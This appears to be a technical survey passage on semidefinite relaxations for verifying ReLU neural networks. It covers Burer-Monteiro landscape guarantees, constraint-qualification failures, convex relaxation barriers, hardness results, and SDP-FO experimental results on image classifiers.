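A low-rank solver can only succeed if the SDP has a low-rank solution. Barvinok and Pataki independently proved that an SDP with m equations and a bounded feasible set has an optimal matrix whose rank r satisfies r(r+1)/2 ≤ m, so r is at most about √(2m). *Deterministic guarantees for Burer-Monteiro factorizations of smooth semidefinite programs* (Boumal, Voroninski and Bandeira, 2018) derives this bound from the geometry of the feasible set. An optimal matrix of rank r can be written as YYᵀ and changed to Y(I + A)Yᵀ, where A is a small symmetric r × r matrix with r(r+1)/2 free entries. If r(r+1)/2 exceeds m, some non-zero A keeps all m equations satisfied. Moving along this A leaves the cost unchanged, because the cost is linear and YYᵀ is optimal. Since the feasible set is bounded, the move eventually drives an eigenvalue to zero, which lowers the rank. Repeating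 this produces an optimal matrix whose rank meets the bound.

Local search may fail to find a low-rank solution even when one exists. The main theorem of Boumal and colleagues addresses this problem for SDPs whose only constraints are equations and positive semidefiniteness. It assumes that the equations are regular, meaning that at every factor Y that satisfies them, their gradients are linearly independent or at least span a space whose dimension stays the same nearby. The feasible factors then form a smooth surface without corners or crossings.

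Under this assumption, if r(r+1)/2 > m, then for almost every cost matrix, every second-order point is a global optimum. At a second-order point, the cost has zero slope and no downward curvature in any direction along the surface. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of symmetric matrices.

The proof starts from a Y whose columns are linearly dependent. A rotation makes one column zero, and the solver can put a small multiple of any vector x there without changing the constraints to first order. Since there is no downward curvature at Y, xᵀSx ≥ 0 for every x, where S is the cost matrix minus the sum of the constraint matrices weighted by their multipliers. So S has no negative eigenvalues, which proves that Y is optimal.

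The remaining step is to show that the columns of Y are linearly dependent. Zero slope means that SY = 0, so if the r columns were independent, S would have at least r zero eigenvalues. Symmetric matrices with that many zero eigenvalues form a set with r(r+1)/2 fewer dimensions than the space of all symmetric matrices. The cost matrix equals S plus a combination of m constraint matrices, which adds back at most m dimensions. When r(r+1)/2 > m, these sums cannot fill the space, so the columns must be dependent for almost every cost matrix.

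The theorem applies to exact second-order points, but a real solver stops at an approximate one. For approximate points, Boumal and colleagues proved approximate optimality only when the factor has one more column than the full matrix has rows, so the method no longer saves memory.

### Failures below and above the threshold

Waldspurger and Waters (2019), in *Rank optimality for the Burer-Monteiro factorization*, lowered the threshold slightly, to r(r+1)/2 + r > m, and proved that it can hardly fall further. If some feasible matrix has rank r* and r(r+1)/2 + r·r* ≤ m, then, under technical conditions that maximum cut satisfies, the factorized problem has spurious local minima for a set of cost matrices with positive volume. For each of these cost matrices, the SDP has a unique solution, which has rank r*. The rank that guarantees success therefore depends mainly on the number of constraints,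 even when the solution has rank one.

Boumal and colleagues left open whether any exceptions exist above the threshold. O'Carroll and colleagues showed that they do by constructing graphs with N vertices that have spurious minima at any rank from 2 to N/2. Boumal and colleagues had already shown that no cost matrix produces spurious minima at ranks above N/2. For a graph with 1,000 vertices, the results combine as follows.

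| Rank r | Spurious second-order points in the maximum-cut relaxation |
|---|---|
| Up to 43 | A set of cost matrices with positive volume has them |
| 44 to 500 | Almost no cost matrix has them, but some do |
| Above 500 | No cost matrix has them |

The four-vector example belongs to the middle row, since at r = 2 the left side of the improved condition is 5 and m is 4. A small change in the weights can remove its spurious minimum. The pair v₂, v₄ can rotate relative to the pair v₁, v₃ without changing the total, so the minimum lies in a flat valley. Raising the weight of one ring edge from 2 to 2.01 gives the valley a slope. The search then follows the slope until the pairs are less than 60 degrees from parallel, where it can descend to the optimum.

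Waldspurger and Waters report that, in many applications, local search succeeds as soon as r slightly exceeds the rank of the solution. Theorems explain this only for special families of problems. *Improved Global Landscape Guarantees for Low-rank Factorization in Synchronization* (2026) covers one such family, in which unknown rotations are recovered from noisy pairwise comparisons. A small rank is enough for these problems if the noise is low.

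Zhang (2022), who later worked with Chiu on verification, proved a guarantee of another kind in *Improved Global Guarantees for the Nonconvex Burer–Monteiro Factorization via Rank Overparameterization*. It applies to minimizing a function of a positive semidefinite matrix when the function's curvature lies between μ and L in every direction. If the solution has rank r*, there are no spurious local minima once

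r > ¼(L/μ − 1)² r*.

The condition does not involve the size of the matrix. With L/μ = 5, any rank above 4r* is enough. Zhang also gives a counterexample whenever r ≤ ¼(L/μ − 1)² + r* − 1, so the condition is close to the best possible.

The guarantee does not apply to verification, because the objective is linear and so has no curvature, and the matrix must satisfy hundreds of constraints that Zhang's setting excludes. A penalty for violating the constraints would add curvature, but only in directions that change the constraint values. For the digit classifier with two layers of 100 neurons, that is about 600 directions out of nearly half a million. Adding a small curvature μ in every direction would make L/μ very large, and for a matrix of this size with r* = 1, the required rank exceeds the number of rows once L/μ passes about 64.

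### Verification objectives are not generic

The survey *Optimization Techniques in Quantum Information* (2025) states that factorization guarantees hold "for generic but not arbitrary objectives". A verification problem has a specific objective, which may not be generic, and inequality constraints, which the theorem of Boumal and colleagues does not allow.

*On the Burer-Monteiro method for general semidefinite programs* (Cifuentes, 2019) extends the theorem to problems with inequality constraints. In this version, m is the largest number of independent constraints that can be active at once, where an inequality is active if it holds with equality. The theorem no longer needs regular constraints to conclude that second-order points are optimal. However, a local minimum at an irregular point may not satisfy the second-order conditions, in which case the theorem does not apply to it.

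Cifuentes also shows that, for a matrix with N rows, a cost matrix can have a spurious second-order point only if it is the sum of a matrix of rank at most N − r and a combination of constraint matrices that can be active together. The verification objective is a weighted sum of last-layer activations. As a matrix, it is non-zero only in the row and column of the constant, so its rank is 2 and it meets this condition for every r up to N − 2. The theorem therefore does not exclude spurious points in verification problems, though there may be none. A variant with a fixed cost matrix and generic constraints does not exclude them either, because it requires the cost matrix to have rank above N − r.

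Wu (2026), in *Simple Cuts, Simple Landscape*, points out that a guarantee for almost every matrix does not establish one for every matrix in a structured family. Wu also shows that structure can help, by proving rank bounds independent of N for some structured problems with unit diagonal. No comparable theorem covers the structure of a ReLU network.

A random perturbation can move a cost matrix out of the exceptional set. *Polynomial time guarantees for the Burer-Monteiro method* (2019) uses this idea, known as smoothed analysis. It shows that after small random changes to the cost and the constraints, the method runs in polynomial time with r slightly above the threshold, at about √(2(1 + η)m) for a small positive η.

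*A Curvature-Aware Rank-Adaptive Distributed Augmented-Lagrangian Solver for Large-Scale SDPs* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) extends both the almost-every guarantee and a smoothed version of it to products of cones, meaning SDPs with several matrices that share constraints. Each matrix must meet its own threshold, so extra columns in one cannot make up for too few in another. A matrix with r_c columns meets its threshold when r_c(r_c+1)/2 exceeds the number of independent constraints that involve it.

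The layer-by-layer relaxation of Batten and colleagues has this form, and the theorem shows a drawback of factorizing it. If layers are 100 neurons wide, a matrix in the middle of the network has 201 rows and must match each neighbour on 5,150 entries. These 10,300 equations alone mean that its factor needs at least 144 columns for the guarantee to apply, which removes most of the saving expected from low rank.

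Smoothed analysis could in principle give verification a real guarantee, because the verifier can perturb its own objective. If the perturbation has size σ and the diagonal of the matrix sums to at most R², the bound changes by at most σR², which the verifier can subtract. But the theorem by Li and colleagues applies only if the solver's remaining slope, suitably scaled, is below σ/(4N³), which is hard to achieve. If R² and N are both 1,000 and the verifier can give up 0.1 of the margin, then σ is 10⁻⁴ and the scaled slope must be below 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴, close to the rounding error of double-precision arithmetic. The theorem also draws the perturbation from all symmetric matrices, so storing it takes about N²/2 numbers, as many as the matrix that the factorization was meant to avoid.

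### The corner of the ReLU

The other obstacle is that a local minimum may not satisfy a regularity condition, the linear independence constraint qualification (LICQ), which holds at a point if the gradients of all active constraints are linearly independent. A local minimum that satisfies LICQ has unique Lagrange multipliers. Chiu and Zhang point out that earlier work often assumed LICQ, and that without it a method with a global guarantee becomes a heuristic.

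The relaxation represents the argument of each ReLU by a vector a, and the constant by a unit vector v₀. Chiu and Zhang prove that LICQ holds for their relaxation if, for every ReLU, a has nonzero components both along v₀ and perpendicular to it. If a is zero, the sphere that contains the activation's vector shrinks to a point, and the gradient of the product condition vanishes. They consider their condition for LICQ mild, and compare it to the assumption, made when training ReLU networks by gradient descent, that the steps do not get stuck exactly at the corner of the ReLU.

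The comparison suits the component along v₀ better than the perpendicular part. On any actual run of the network, all the vectors lie along v₀ and every perpendicular part is zero. If a neuron is on, the gradient of its product condition is then parallel to that of x ≥ z, which is active. If the neuron is off, it is parallel to that of x ≥ 0. LICQ therefore fails at every such point. This has two consequences:

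- Every verification problem has irregular feasible points, so the regularity assumption of Boumal and colleagues never holds for this relaxation.
- When the relaxation is exact and its solution is an actual run of the network, the multipliers there are not unique. The solver may then return multipliers that prove a weaker bound than others would.

### Raising the rank

Chiu and Zhang's step for escaping a bad stopping point, which adds a column to the factor, relies on the multipliers. Suppose the solver stops where the smallest eigenvalue of S is −γ, with γ positive, and let ξ be the corresponding eigenvector of length one. In the new column of V, the entries for layer k are

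t(ξ₀u_k + ξ_k),

where t is a small step, ξ₀ is the eigenvector's entry for the constant, and u_k contains the current activations. If the point satisfies their condition on the ReLU arguments, corrections of order t² to the other entries keep all the constraints satisfied, and the objective falls by t²γ. The solver restarts from the new point with rank r + 1 and the old multipliers. Repeating this is known as the Riemannian staircase.

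In the four-vector example, the eigenvector is proportional to (1, −1, 1, −1). The added column tilts v₁ and v₃ up out of the plane by t, and v₂ and v₄ down by t. The total becomes −2 − 4t², which reaches −6 at t = 1. All four vectors then lie on one line, so the solution has rank one, but the search needed a third dimension to reach it.

Li and colleagues prove that an idealized staircase, which finds an exact second-order point at each rank, stops at or before the threshold for almost every cost matrix. They do not bound the work needed at each rank.

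For Chiu and Zhang's network with two layers of 100 neurons, n is 984. The rank that guarantees success is of order √n, or about 31, whereas their experiments never needed a rank above 10. The relaxation has 602 constraints: one for the input ball, one for the constant, 200 product equations and 400 inequalities. Counting these gives a more exact figure, 35, which is the smallest r with r(r+1)/2 > 602.

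| | Rank | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Highest rank needed in the experiments | 10 | 9,840 |
| Rank threshold | 35 | 34,440 |
| Full matrix | 985 | 485,605 |

The threshold also rises with the number of constraints. If the input set is a box and every activation has a range constraint, the count becomes 1,585 and the threshold 56. The factor still has only about a ninth as many unknowns as the full matrix, so reaching the threshold would be computationally practical for this network. However, the guarantee does not apply because the objective has rank 2 and some feasible points are irregular, so reaching rank 35 does not rule out spurious minima. The smallest eigenvalue of S, which the verifier has to compute anyway, provides the evidence that a solver has succeeded.

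### Multipliers for the doubly non-negative relaxation

The doubly non-negative relaxation of Zhang and colleagues violates LICQ on a much larger scale. It has two variables per neuron, x and x − z, and at least one is zero on any actual run of the network. Every product that involves a zero variable is also zero, so its non-negativity constraint is active. If half the variables of a matrix with 300 rows are zero, about 34,000 of these constraints are active. A factor of rank 2 has only 600 unknowns, so the gradients of these constraints cannot have the linear independence that LICQ requires.

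For the standard relaxation, a negative eigenvalue of S shows that a point satisfying LICQ is not optimal, because no other multipliers exist. Without uniqueness, it shows nothing. Zhang and colleagues therefore keep the solver's factor Y fixed and search for the multipliers that make the smallest eigenvalue of S as large as possible. The multipliers must satisfy three conditions:

1. SY = 0, so the slope is zero at Y.
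2. The multiplier of every inactive inequality is zero.
3. The multipliers of the inequalities have the correct sign.

This is a convex problem. If the largest value is zero or more, Y is a global optimum. If it is negative and the relaxation has a strictly feasible matrix, one that satisfies the constraints and has no zero eigenvalues, Y is not optimal. A numerical solver meets the first two conditions only approximately, so Zhang and colleagues allow errors as large as those in the solver's multipliers.

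On small random networks, Zhang and colleagues' rank-2 solver reached the optimum of the relaxation in 84–100% of queries, depending on the network's shape, and the search never certified a suboptimal point. In 0.075% of queries, the bound matched the exact answer but the search timed out before finding a certificate. For the remaining failures, the method has no procedure for raising the rank like the Riemannian staircase. The paper leaves such a procedure, and the theory to support it, to future work.

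### Deep networks without an interior

Strict feasibility becomes harder to satisfy as networks get deeper. *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* measures this on networks with 20 neurons per layer, trained on digit images shrunk to 5 × 5 pixels. For each verification problem, it computes how large the smallest eigenvalue of a feasible matrix can be. This maximum averaged 2 × 10⁻⁵ with two layers and 4 × 10⁻⁹ with eight. With ten layers, a solver using 512-bit arithmetic finished 18% of the problems, and the values it found were zero to within numerical error. With 16 layers, it finished none.

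Always-off neurons are one reason the feasible set can lack an interior. Bound propagation finds and removes some of them, but missing even one eliminates the interior, and a deeper network has more neurons to miss. Small weights have a similar effect. If the weights and bias feeding a neuron are all small, its diagonal entry in the matrix is small, and so is the matrix's smallest eigenvalue, which cannot exceed any diagonal entry.

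A case with one always-off activation x shows the effect on the bound. Let q be the matrix entry for x². Positive semidefiniteness requires q ≥ x², and the range constraint requires q ≤ 0, so x must be 0 and its minimum is 0. With a multiplier y on the range constraint, the dual bound is the minimum of x + yq over all q ≥ x², which is −1/(4y). This bound is valid for every positive y and approaches 0 as y grows, but it does not reach 0 for any finite y. Getting within 0.001 takes y = 250, and getting within 0.000001 takes y = 250,000.

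The same holds for a whole network when the relaxation limits the sum of the diagonal entries, as Chiu and Zhang's does. Multipliers can bring the bound as close to the optimum as desired, but they may have to grow without limit. The 2025 paper predicts that this will affect first-order methods more than interior-point methods, because first-order methods do not use second derivatives. However, it tests only interior-point solvers.

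Dropping the range constraints on intermediate layers helped most. On full-size digit images and in ordinary precision, the solver succeeded with the standard formulation on 98% of problems with eight layers, 14% with ten and none with twelve. Without the intermediate ranges, it succeeded on all problems with up to twelve layers and 66% with sixteen. The paper reports little loss of tightness and concludes that the ranges do more harm than good. Raghunathan and colleagues, however, found that the relaxation without the ranges left over 90% of test images uncertified. The newer comparison averages only over problems that every method solved, which excludes most of the deep networks, and it uses networks with layers only 20 neurons wide. It therefore does not show that wide or deep networks can do without the ranges.

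A missing interior would also weaken the multiplier search of Zhang and colleagues. Any certificate the search found would still be valid, but failing to find one would no longer show that the solver had stopped at the wrong point.

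## Theorems on how tight the relaxations are

Solving a relaxation exactly still leaves the relaxation gap. In the running example, the true maximum is 2, while the LP relaxation gives 3 and the SDP relaxation gives 2.414. More computing time would not tighten these bounds, so a tighter bound requires a different relaxation.

### The convex relaxation barrier

In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed that many of the fast verifiers published by then under different names approximate the same problem. These methods keep the linear steps of a network exact and relax each activation function separately, given a range for its input. For a ReLU, the best relaxation of this kind is the triangle. CROWN and several methods based on duality belong to this group, so none of them can give tighter bounds than the triangle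 LP with the tightest input ranges that such LPs can compute.

Salman and colleagues proved that attaching multipliers directly to the original equations x = ReLU(z) and optimizing over them gives exactly the same bound as the triangle relaxation. For fixed multipliers, the Lagrangian splits into one term per neuron, and each term is linear in the pair (z, x). A linear function has the same extreme values on the bent line of the ReLU as on the triangle around it, so keeping the exact ReLU does not tighten the bound. In the running example, both methods give a bound of 3. The result also covers sigmoid, tanh and several other activation functions.

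The theorem doesn't show how loose this best LP is, so Salman and colleagues measured it, using a cluster of 1,000 nodes and more than 22 CPU-years. They tested several networks, including an adversarially trained digit classifier with two layers of 100 neurons. For pixel changes of up to 0.1 on this classifier, a fast approximate method reached a verified accuracy of 29%, the best LP reached 38%, and an exact solver with a one-hour limit reached 66%. Attacks gave an upper bound of 84%. Most of the gap was therefore due to the relaxation, and better LP solvers could not have closed it.

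The barrier does not apply to branch and bound, methods based on Lipschitz constants (limits on how fast the output can change), or the SDP relaxation. The SDP relaxation is exempt because its multipliers apply to products such as x(x − z), which link the neurons.

### Stronger linear relaxations

Linear constraints can also overcome the barrier. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) treats each ReLU as a function of all the neuron's inputs, whereas the triangle relaxation uses only their weighted sum z. The paper reports that a fast propagation method built on this idea outperformed the best possible method subject to the barrier.

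In the running example, this gives an exact bound, which is tighter than the SDP bound. On the input box, x₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) is at most 1 + x₂, because x₁ + x₂ and 0 are both at most 1 + x₂. Similarly, x₄ ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding the two inequalities gives x₃ + x₄ ≤ 2. But the number of constraints of this kind grows exponentially with the number of inputs to a neuron, so a verifier has to search for the useful ones.

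Multi-neuron relaxations relax groups of ReLUs jointly. In *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) proved that the error can be arbitrarily large even for the strongest conceivable version, which finds the exact convex hull of every layer and is far beyond any practical method.

Their example has two inputs between −1 and 1. The first layer maps the inputs (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) to the activations (2, 0) and (0, 2). The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1| from the activations (u₁, u₂), and the result is at least 1 for every pair the first layer can produce. A convex set that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) must also contain their midpoint (1, 1), where the result is 0. No input leads to (1, 1), but a relaxation that handles one layer at a time cannot exclude it. Multiplying the output weights by 1,000 makes the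 error 1,000 times larger.

Relaxing several layers together does not solve the problem. If each jointly relaxed block is limited to a fixed fraction of the layers below 100%, Mao and colleagues can insert layers that copy their input until no block spans both halves of the network. They checked all their proofs in Lean and named the result the universal convex barrier. The name is slightly too strong, since a relaxation that takes the convex hull of the whole network at once is exact, although it requires too much computation.

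The paper also shows an advantage of multi-neuron relaxations over single-neuron ones. The triangle relaxation cannot exactly bound any ReLU network that computes max(x₁, x₂) on the unit square. Every continuous piecewise linear function, including this one, can be computed by some network that the layer-wise hull bounds exactly. The general method for constructing such a network builds the exact answer into it, so the method is no use for verification. In branch and bound, the hull never needs more cases than a single-neuron relaxation in the worst case, and in one example it needs exponentially fewer.

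### Why depth loosens the SDP relaxation

The theorems of Mao and colleagues concern linear constraints on the activations. The SDP relaxation also constrains their squares and products, so it needs a separate analysis. *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, 2020) studies a variant of the attack problem in which the goal is to find the smallest change to an input that brings the last layer's activations within a distance ρ of a chosen target. Zhang calls the relaxation tight if its only solution has rank one, so that all the vectors lie along v₀.

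Zhang proves that the relaxation is tight for one hidden layer under either of two conditions. The first is that the original input already meets the target, so the answer is zero. The second is that ρ is small compared with the target activations and the input is not too far away, which places the whole target region where every ReLU is on. The result therefore does not establish tightness for every one-layer problem, and the running example, which has one hidden layer, has a gap of 0.41. Zhang also found that the relaxation of the ordinary attack problem is generally loose even for one layer, though it can be nearly tight.

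With more layers, the relaxation is usually loose for Zhang's variant as well. Zhang explains this with a network that applies the ReLU twice. Since ReLU(ReLU(x)) = ReLU(x), the second layer changes nothing in the network, but it does change the relaxation. Suppose the input is −0.5 and the output must come within 0.5 of 1. The smallest change that achieves this is 1, which moves the input to 0.5. Solving the relaxation for different numbers of ReLUs in a row gives:

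| ReLUs in a row | True smallest change | Relaxed bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.975 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.57 |
| Very many | 1 | approaches 0.5 |

The bound falls because the vectors can turn. The product condition puts each activation's vector on a sphere that has the argument's vector as a diameter, so turning by an angle δ from one layer to the next multiplies the vector's length by cos δ. Turning 90 degrees in one layer would reduce the length to zero, but spreading the turn evenly over ten layers keeps 88% of it, and over a hundred layers keeps 99%. In a deep network, the vectors can start far from v₀, where a smaller change to the input is enough, and turn back to v₀ by the output while losing almost no length.

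Zhang describes the same effect in terms of the shape of the region that the first activation's vector must reach. With one layer, this region is a ball whose closest point to the origin lies on the v₀ axis, and every other point is clearly farther away. A second layer replaces the ball with a hyperboloid, which has points off the axis that are almost as close. On a convolutional digit classifier, Zhang found the relaxation tight in 100% of cases with one layer and 0% with two or more. The test only checks whether the solution has rank one, so it doesn't measure the size of the gap when the relaxation fails.

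Zhang's relaxation leaves out the range constraints that Raghunathan and colleagues add for intermediate activations. These constraints limit how far the vectors can turn away from v₀. For an activation between 0 and u, the constraint is |v|² ≤ u(v·v₀), so a vector at an angle θ to v₀ can be no longer than u cos θ. This may partly explain why the relaxation certified so few images without the ranges. However, bound propagation usually gives wider ranges in deeper layers, and a large u restricts the vectors very little.

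### From the ordinary SDP to an exact convex program

*A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (Brown, Schmerling and colleagues, 2022) starts instead with a convex problem that has no relaxation gap, then weakens it until it can be solved.

Any matrix without negative eigenvalues is a sum of rank-one matrices, each of which is the table of products of a single list of numbers. In the running example, the optimal SDP matrix is the sum of two such tables, one for each coordinate of the vectors:

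| | Constant | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First list | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.207 | 1.207 |
| Second list | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Neither list is a real run of the network, because the product x₃(x₃ − x₁ − x₂) should be zero but is 0.25 in the first list and −0.25 in the second. The relaxation requires only that these two values sum to zero, so the errors cancel.

Brown and colleagues prevent this cancellation by treating the activation x and the excess x − z as separate variables and requiring the matrix to be completely positive, meaning that it is a sum of outer products of non-negative vectors with themselves. Each vector then contributes a non-negative product of x and x − z, so the products can sum to zero only if each is zero. The formulation also includes each of the network's linear equations in squared form, which forces every vector to satisfy it. Together, these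 constraints make the optimum equal the true worst case.

This completely positive program is convex, but checking whether a matrix is completely positive is NP-hard. The doubly non-negative relaxation instead requires only that the matrix have no negative eigenvalues and no negative entries, which are both easy to check. These conditions are equivalent to complete positivity for matrices with up to four rows but weaker for larger ones, because a larger matrix can meet both conditions without being a sum of outer products of non-negative vectors with themselves.

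In the running example, this relaxation is strictly tighter than the ordinary SDP. In the SDP's only optimal solution, the excesses of the two ReLUs have the vectors (0.207, −0.5) and (0.207, 0.5). Their inner product is −0.207, which the new constraint forbids. Solutions of the doubly non-negative relaxation also automatically satisfy the product of any two of its linear inequalities. Boyer and colleagues had added such products to an SDP explicitly, which greatly increased the running time.

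A sequence of increasingly tight SDPs lies between the doubly non-negative relaxation and the exact program. Brown and colleagues take this sequence from work by Pablo Parrilo. The steps compare as follows, where N is the number of rows in the exact program's matrix and is at least 2n because each neuron has two variables.

| Relaxation | Size | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SDP | One matrix with n + 1 rows, about 4n constraints | Grows with width and depth on random networks |
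| Doubly non-negative | One matrix with N rows, about N²/2 extra inequalities | Often zero on tiny random networks |
| Next SDP in the sequence | About N matrices with N rows each | At most that of the doubly non-negative relaxation |
| Completely positive | One matrix with N rows, NP-hard to check | Zero |

On random networks with ten hidden neurons, Brown and colleagues found that the doubly non-negative relaxation was often exact, while the relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues never was. In newer experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the doubly non-negative relaxation was exact in all but two instances, though they leave open whether this holds for larger, trained networks. Most of the tightness therefore comes from going one step above the ordinary SDP, where the number of constraints begins to grow with the square of the network's size.

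### The cost of replacing a ball with a box

The shape of the input set also makes the bounds looser. Bound propagation builds its linear bounds for a box, so if the specification uses a Euclidean ball of radius ρ, the method first encloses the ball in a box that extends ρ in each direction. With n input values, the corners of this box are √n·ρ from the center. For an image of 784 pixels, the box contains inputs 28 times as far from the center as the specification allows.

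A single layer of ReLUs shows how this affects the bound. Take the sum of ReLU(xᵢ) over n inputs, with the ball centered at zero. Since ReLU(xᵢ) = xᵢ/2 + |xᵢ|/2, the sum equals ½Σxᵢ + ½Σ|xᵢ|. The first part is already linear, so a linear upper bound needs only a constant that covers the second part:

- On the box, each |xᵢ| can reach ρ, so the constant is nρ/2.
- On the ball, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives Σ|xᵢ| ≤ √n·ρ, so √n·ρ/2 is enough.

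The box constant is larger by a factor of √n. Chiu and colleagues prove that, for one ReLU layer and a ball around zero, √n is the largest factor by which the box can worsen this constant, and that an SDP argument gives the best constant exactly. Their SDP-CROWN verifier applies the same idea to deeper networks and other centers. For these cases they have experiments but no formula for the gain. If the specification is a box, there is no ball to enclose, so this loss does not arise.

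### Hardness of approximation

A better relaxation might avoid all these losses, but complexity theory limits what it could guarantee. Froese and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can approximate a network's maximum output within any factor. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves a similar limit for the smallest input change that causes an error, measured by the sum of its absolute values. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an answer within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n for a network with n neurons. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9.

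OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026 (Scott Aaronson, "The Mathocalypse", October 2026). Prasad Raghavendra proved in 2008 that, if the conjecture is true and P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a better approximation ratio than a standard SDP relaxation for constraint satisfaction problems such as maximum cut. Verification is a different problem, so the result doesn't establish how tight an SDP relaxation is for a ReLU network.

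### Tight enough for a proof

A proof needs only a gap smaller than the margin by which the property holds, not an exact bound, so these results are less discouraging than they look. In the running example, the SDP relaxation has a gap of 0.41, so it can prove that the output stays below 2.6, where the margin is 0.6. It cannot prove that the output stays below 2.3, which is also true but has a margin of only 0.3. Chiu and colleagues accept that every convex relaxation becomes loose when the input set is large enough, but point out that tightness matters only for sets in which an attack has not already found a counterexample.

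Verification remains hard in the worst case even with a margin. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) prove that for deep ReLU networks with one input and four neurons per layer, it is NP-hard to distinguish those whose minimum output is 0 from those whose minimum is at least ½. Their construction encodes a candidate solution to a 3-SAT formula in the base-4 digits of the input. The layers then read the digits one by one and test each clause. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) extends this kind of hardness to common smooth activation functions at width six, again with a margin.

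To read the later digits, the networks of Bournez and colleagues must magnify tiny input differences by a factor that grows exponentially with the formula's size. A network trained to ignore small input changes should behave very differently, so these constructions are weak evidence about how hard such a network is to verify.

Training can also shrink the gap. Salman and colleagues tested a second digit classifier with the same two layers of 100 neurons, trained to do well on an LP bound. For pixel changes of up to 0.1, the best LP reached a verified accuracy of 83%, close to the exact value of 86%. The same LP had reached only 38% on the adversarially trained network. The LP-trained network misclassified slightly more unaltered test images, 4.1% compared with 3.3% for the adversarially trained one. Training for larger pixel changes raised this error steeply, to 39% for changes of up to 0.3.

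## Experiments that solve the semidefinite relaxation directly

Theory doesn't settle how tight the SDP relaxation is on trained networks, so it has to be measured. Most experiments use small image classifiers and report two percentages. The verified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust. The attack upper bound is the share that the network still classifies correctly under PGD (projected gradient descent), an attack that uses gradients to search for a misclassified image. The true share of robust images lies between the two. The difference between them, called the accuracy gap, is the largest share of test images that could be robust without the verifier proving it.

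### SDP-FO at 10,000 activations and more

Until 2020, SDP verifiers handled networks with about 1,000 activations. Dathathri and colleagues reached about 20,000 with SDP-FO, the first-order solver whose memory grows only linearly with the number of activations. Their two main architectures have two convolutional layers and one fully connected hidden layer. CNN-A has about 200,000 parameters and 10,000 activations, and CNN-B has about 2 million parameters and 20,000 activations. Neither was trained to make verification easier, but all the networks below were trained adversarially, which means they learned from attacked images. The images are digits from MNIST and small colour photos from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

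| Network | Largest pixel change | LP | SDP-FO | Attack upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 0.1 | 26.6% | 91.0% | 93.4% |
| CNN-A, digits | 0.1 | 0.4% | 87.8% | 95.2% |
| CNN-A, digits | 0.3 | 0.2% | 43.4% | 80.0% |
| CNN-A, photos | 2/255 | 5.8% | 39.6% | 53.8% |
| CNN-B, photos | 2/255 | 2.2% | 32.8% | 64.0% |

This was a large advance at the time. On CNN-A with a pixel change of 0.1, the LP relaxation proved robustness for almost no inputs, while the SDP relaxation proved it for most of the inputs on which an attack had failed.

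Dathathri and colleagues also verified a different kind of property, on a decoder that turns a short code into a picture of a digit. The property was that small changes to the code keep the squared distance between the picture and the original below a threshold. An SDP can handle this quadratic property directly, whereas an LP needs a further relaxation. SDP-FO proved the property for half the images at changes about 50 times as large as interval arithmetic could handle.

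On a P100 graphics processor, SDP-FO took up to 15 minutes per verification problem for a fully connected network, up to three hours for a convolutional network, and under 7 hours for the decoder. Each image has nine wrong labels to check, so a convolutional network could take more than a day per image. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) similarly reports that SDP-FO takes over 20 hours per image.

### A wider gap with memory to spare

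The last two rows of the table are the most relevant to scale. CNN-B withstood more attacks than CNN-A, but SDP-FO proved fewer of its images robust, and the gap between accuracy under attack and proven accuracy rose from 14 points to 31. Dathathri and colleagues write that the gap grew further with network size in preliminary experiments. Their solver's memory use is linear, so it could in principle run on extremely large networks, but "in practice, we observe loose bounds with large networks". The bounds therefore became too weak to be useful well before the solver ran out of memory. The published figures cover only two sizes of convolutional network, so they show that the gap widened but not how fast it grows with network size.

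Training affected the size of the gap but not its direction. When the training attacks were twice as strong, the gap was 9 points for CNN-A and 16 for CNN-B. Training on the stronger attacks also reduced accuracy on unaltered photos, from 80.3% to 72.0% for CNN-B.

A widening gap can come from the relaxation or from a solver that stops short of the optimum. Dathathri and colleagues could separate the two only on a fully connected network small enough for an interior-point solver. Over ten images, the SDP optimum was 0.80 from the attack's value on average, and SDP-FO added another 0.10, so most of the looseness on this network came from the relaxation. Simply computing the activation ranges with CROWN instead of interval arithmetic removed part of that looseness and raised the verified accuracy from 83.0% to 91.2%. No interior-point solution exists for CNN-A or CNN-B, so the cause of their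 wider gap is unknown. They conclude that further scaling needs a better formulation or a better optimizer, but do not decide between them.

Later runs by another team suggest that the optimizer can also fail badly. *A Semidefinite Relaxation Based Branch-and-Bound Method for Tight Neural Network Verification* (Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio, 2023) lists results for SDP-FO that Batten and colleagues published in 2021. On a classifier with one hidden layer, SDP-FO verified 64% of 100 images, while Dathathri and colleagues had reported 85.2% of 500. On three deeper digit classifiers, SDP-FO verified no images, while an interior-point solver working on the standard SDP relaxation verified 52%, 22% and 76%.

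SDP-FO and the interior-point solver should reach the same optimum if they start from the same activation ranges, so most of this difference probably comes from poor convergence. That would fit the prediction in *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* that deep networks hurt first-order methods more. However, SDP-FO also verified nothing on a photo classifier with just two hidden layers of 20 neurons, so depth cannot be the only cause.

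### Branch and bound on the same networks

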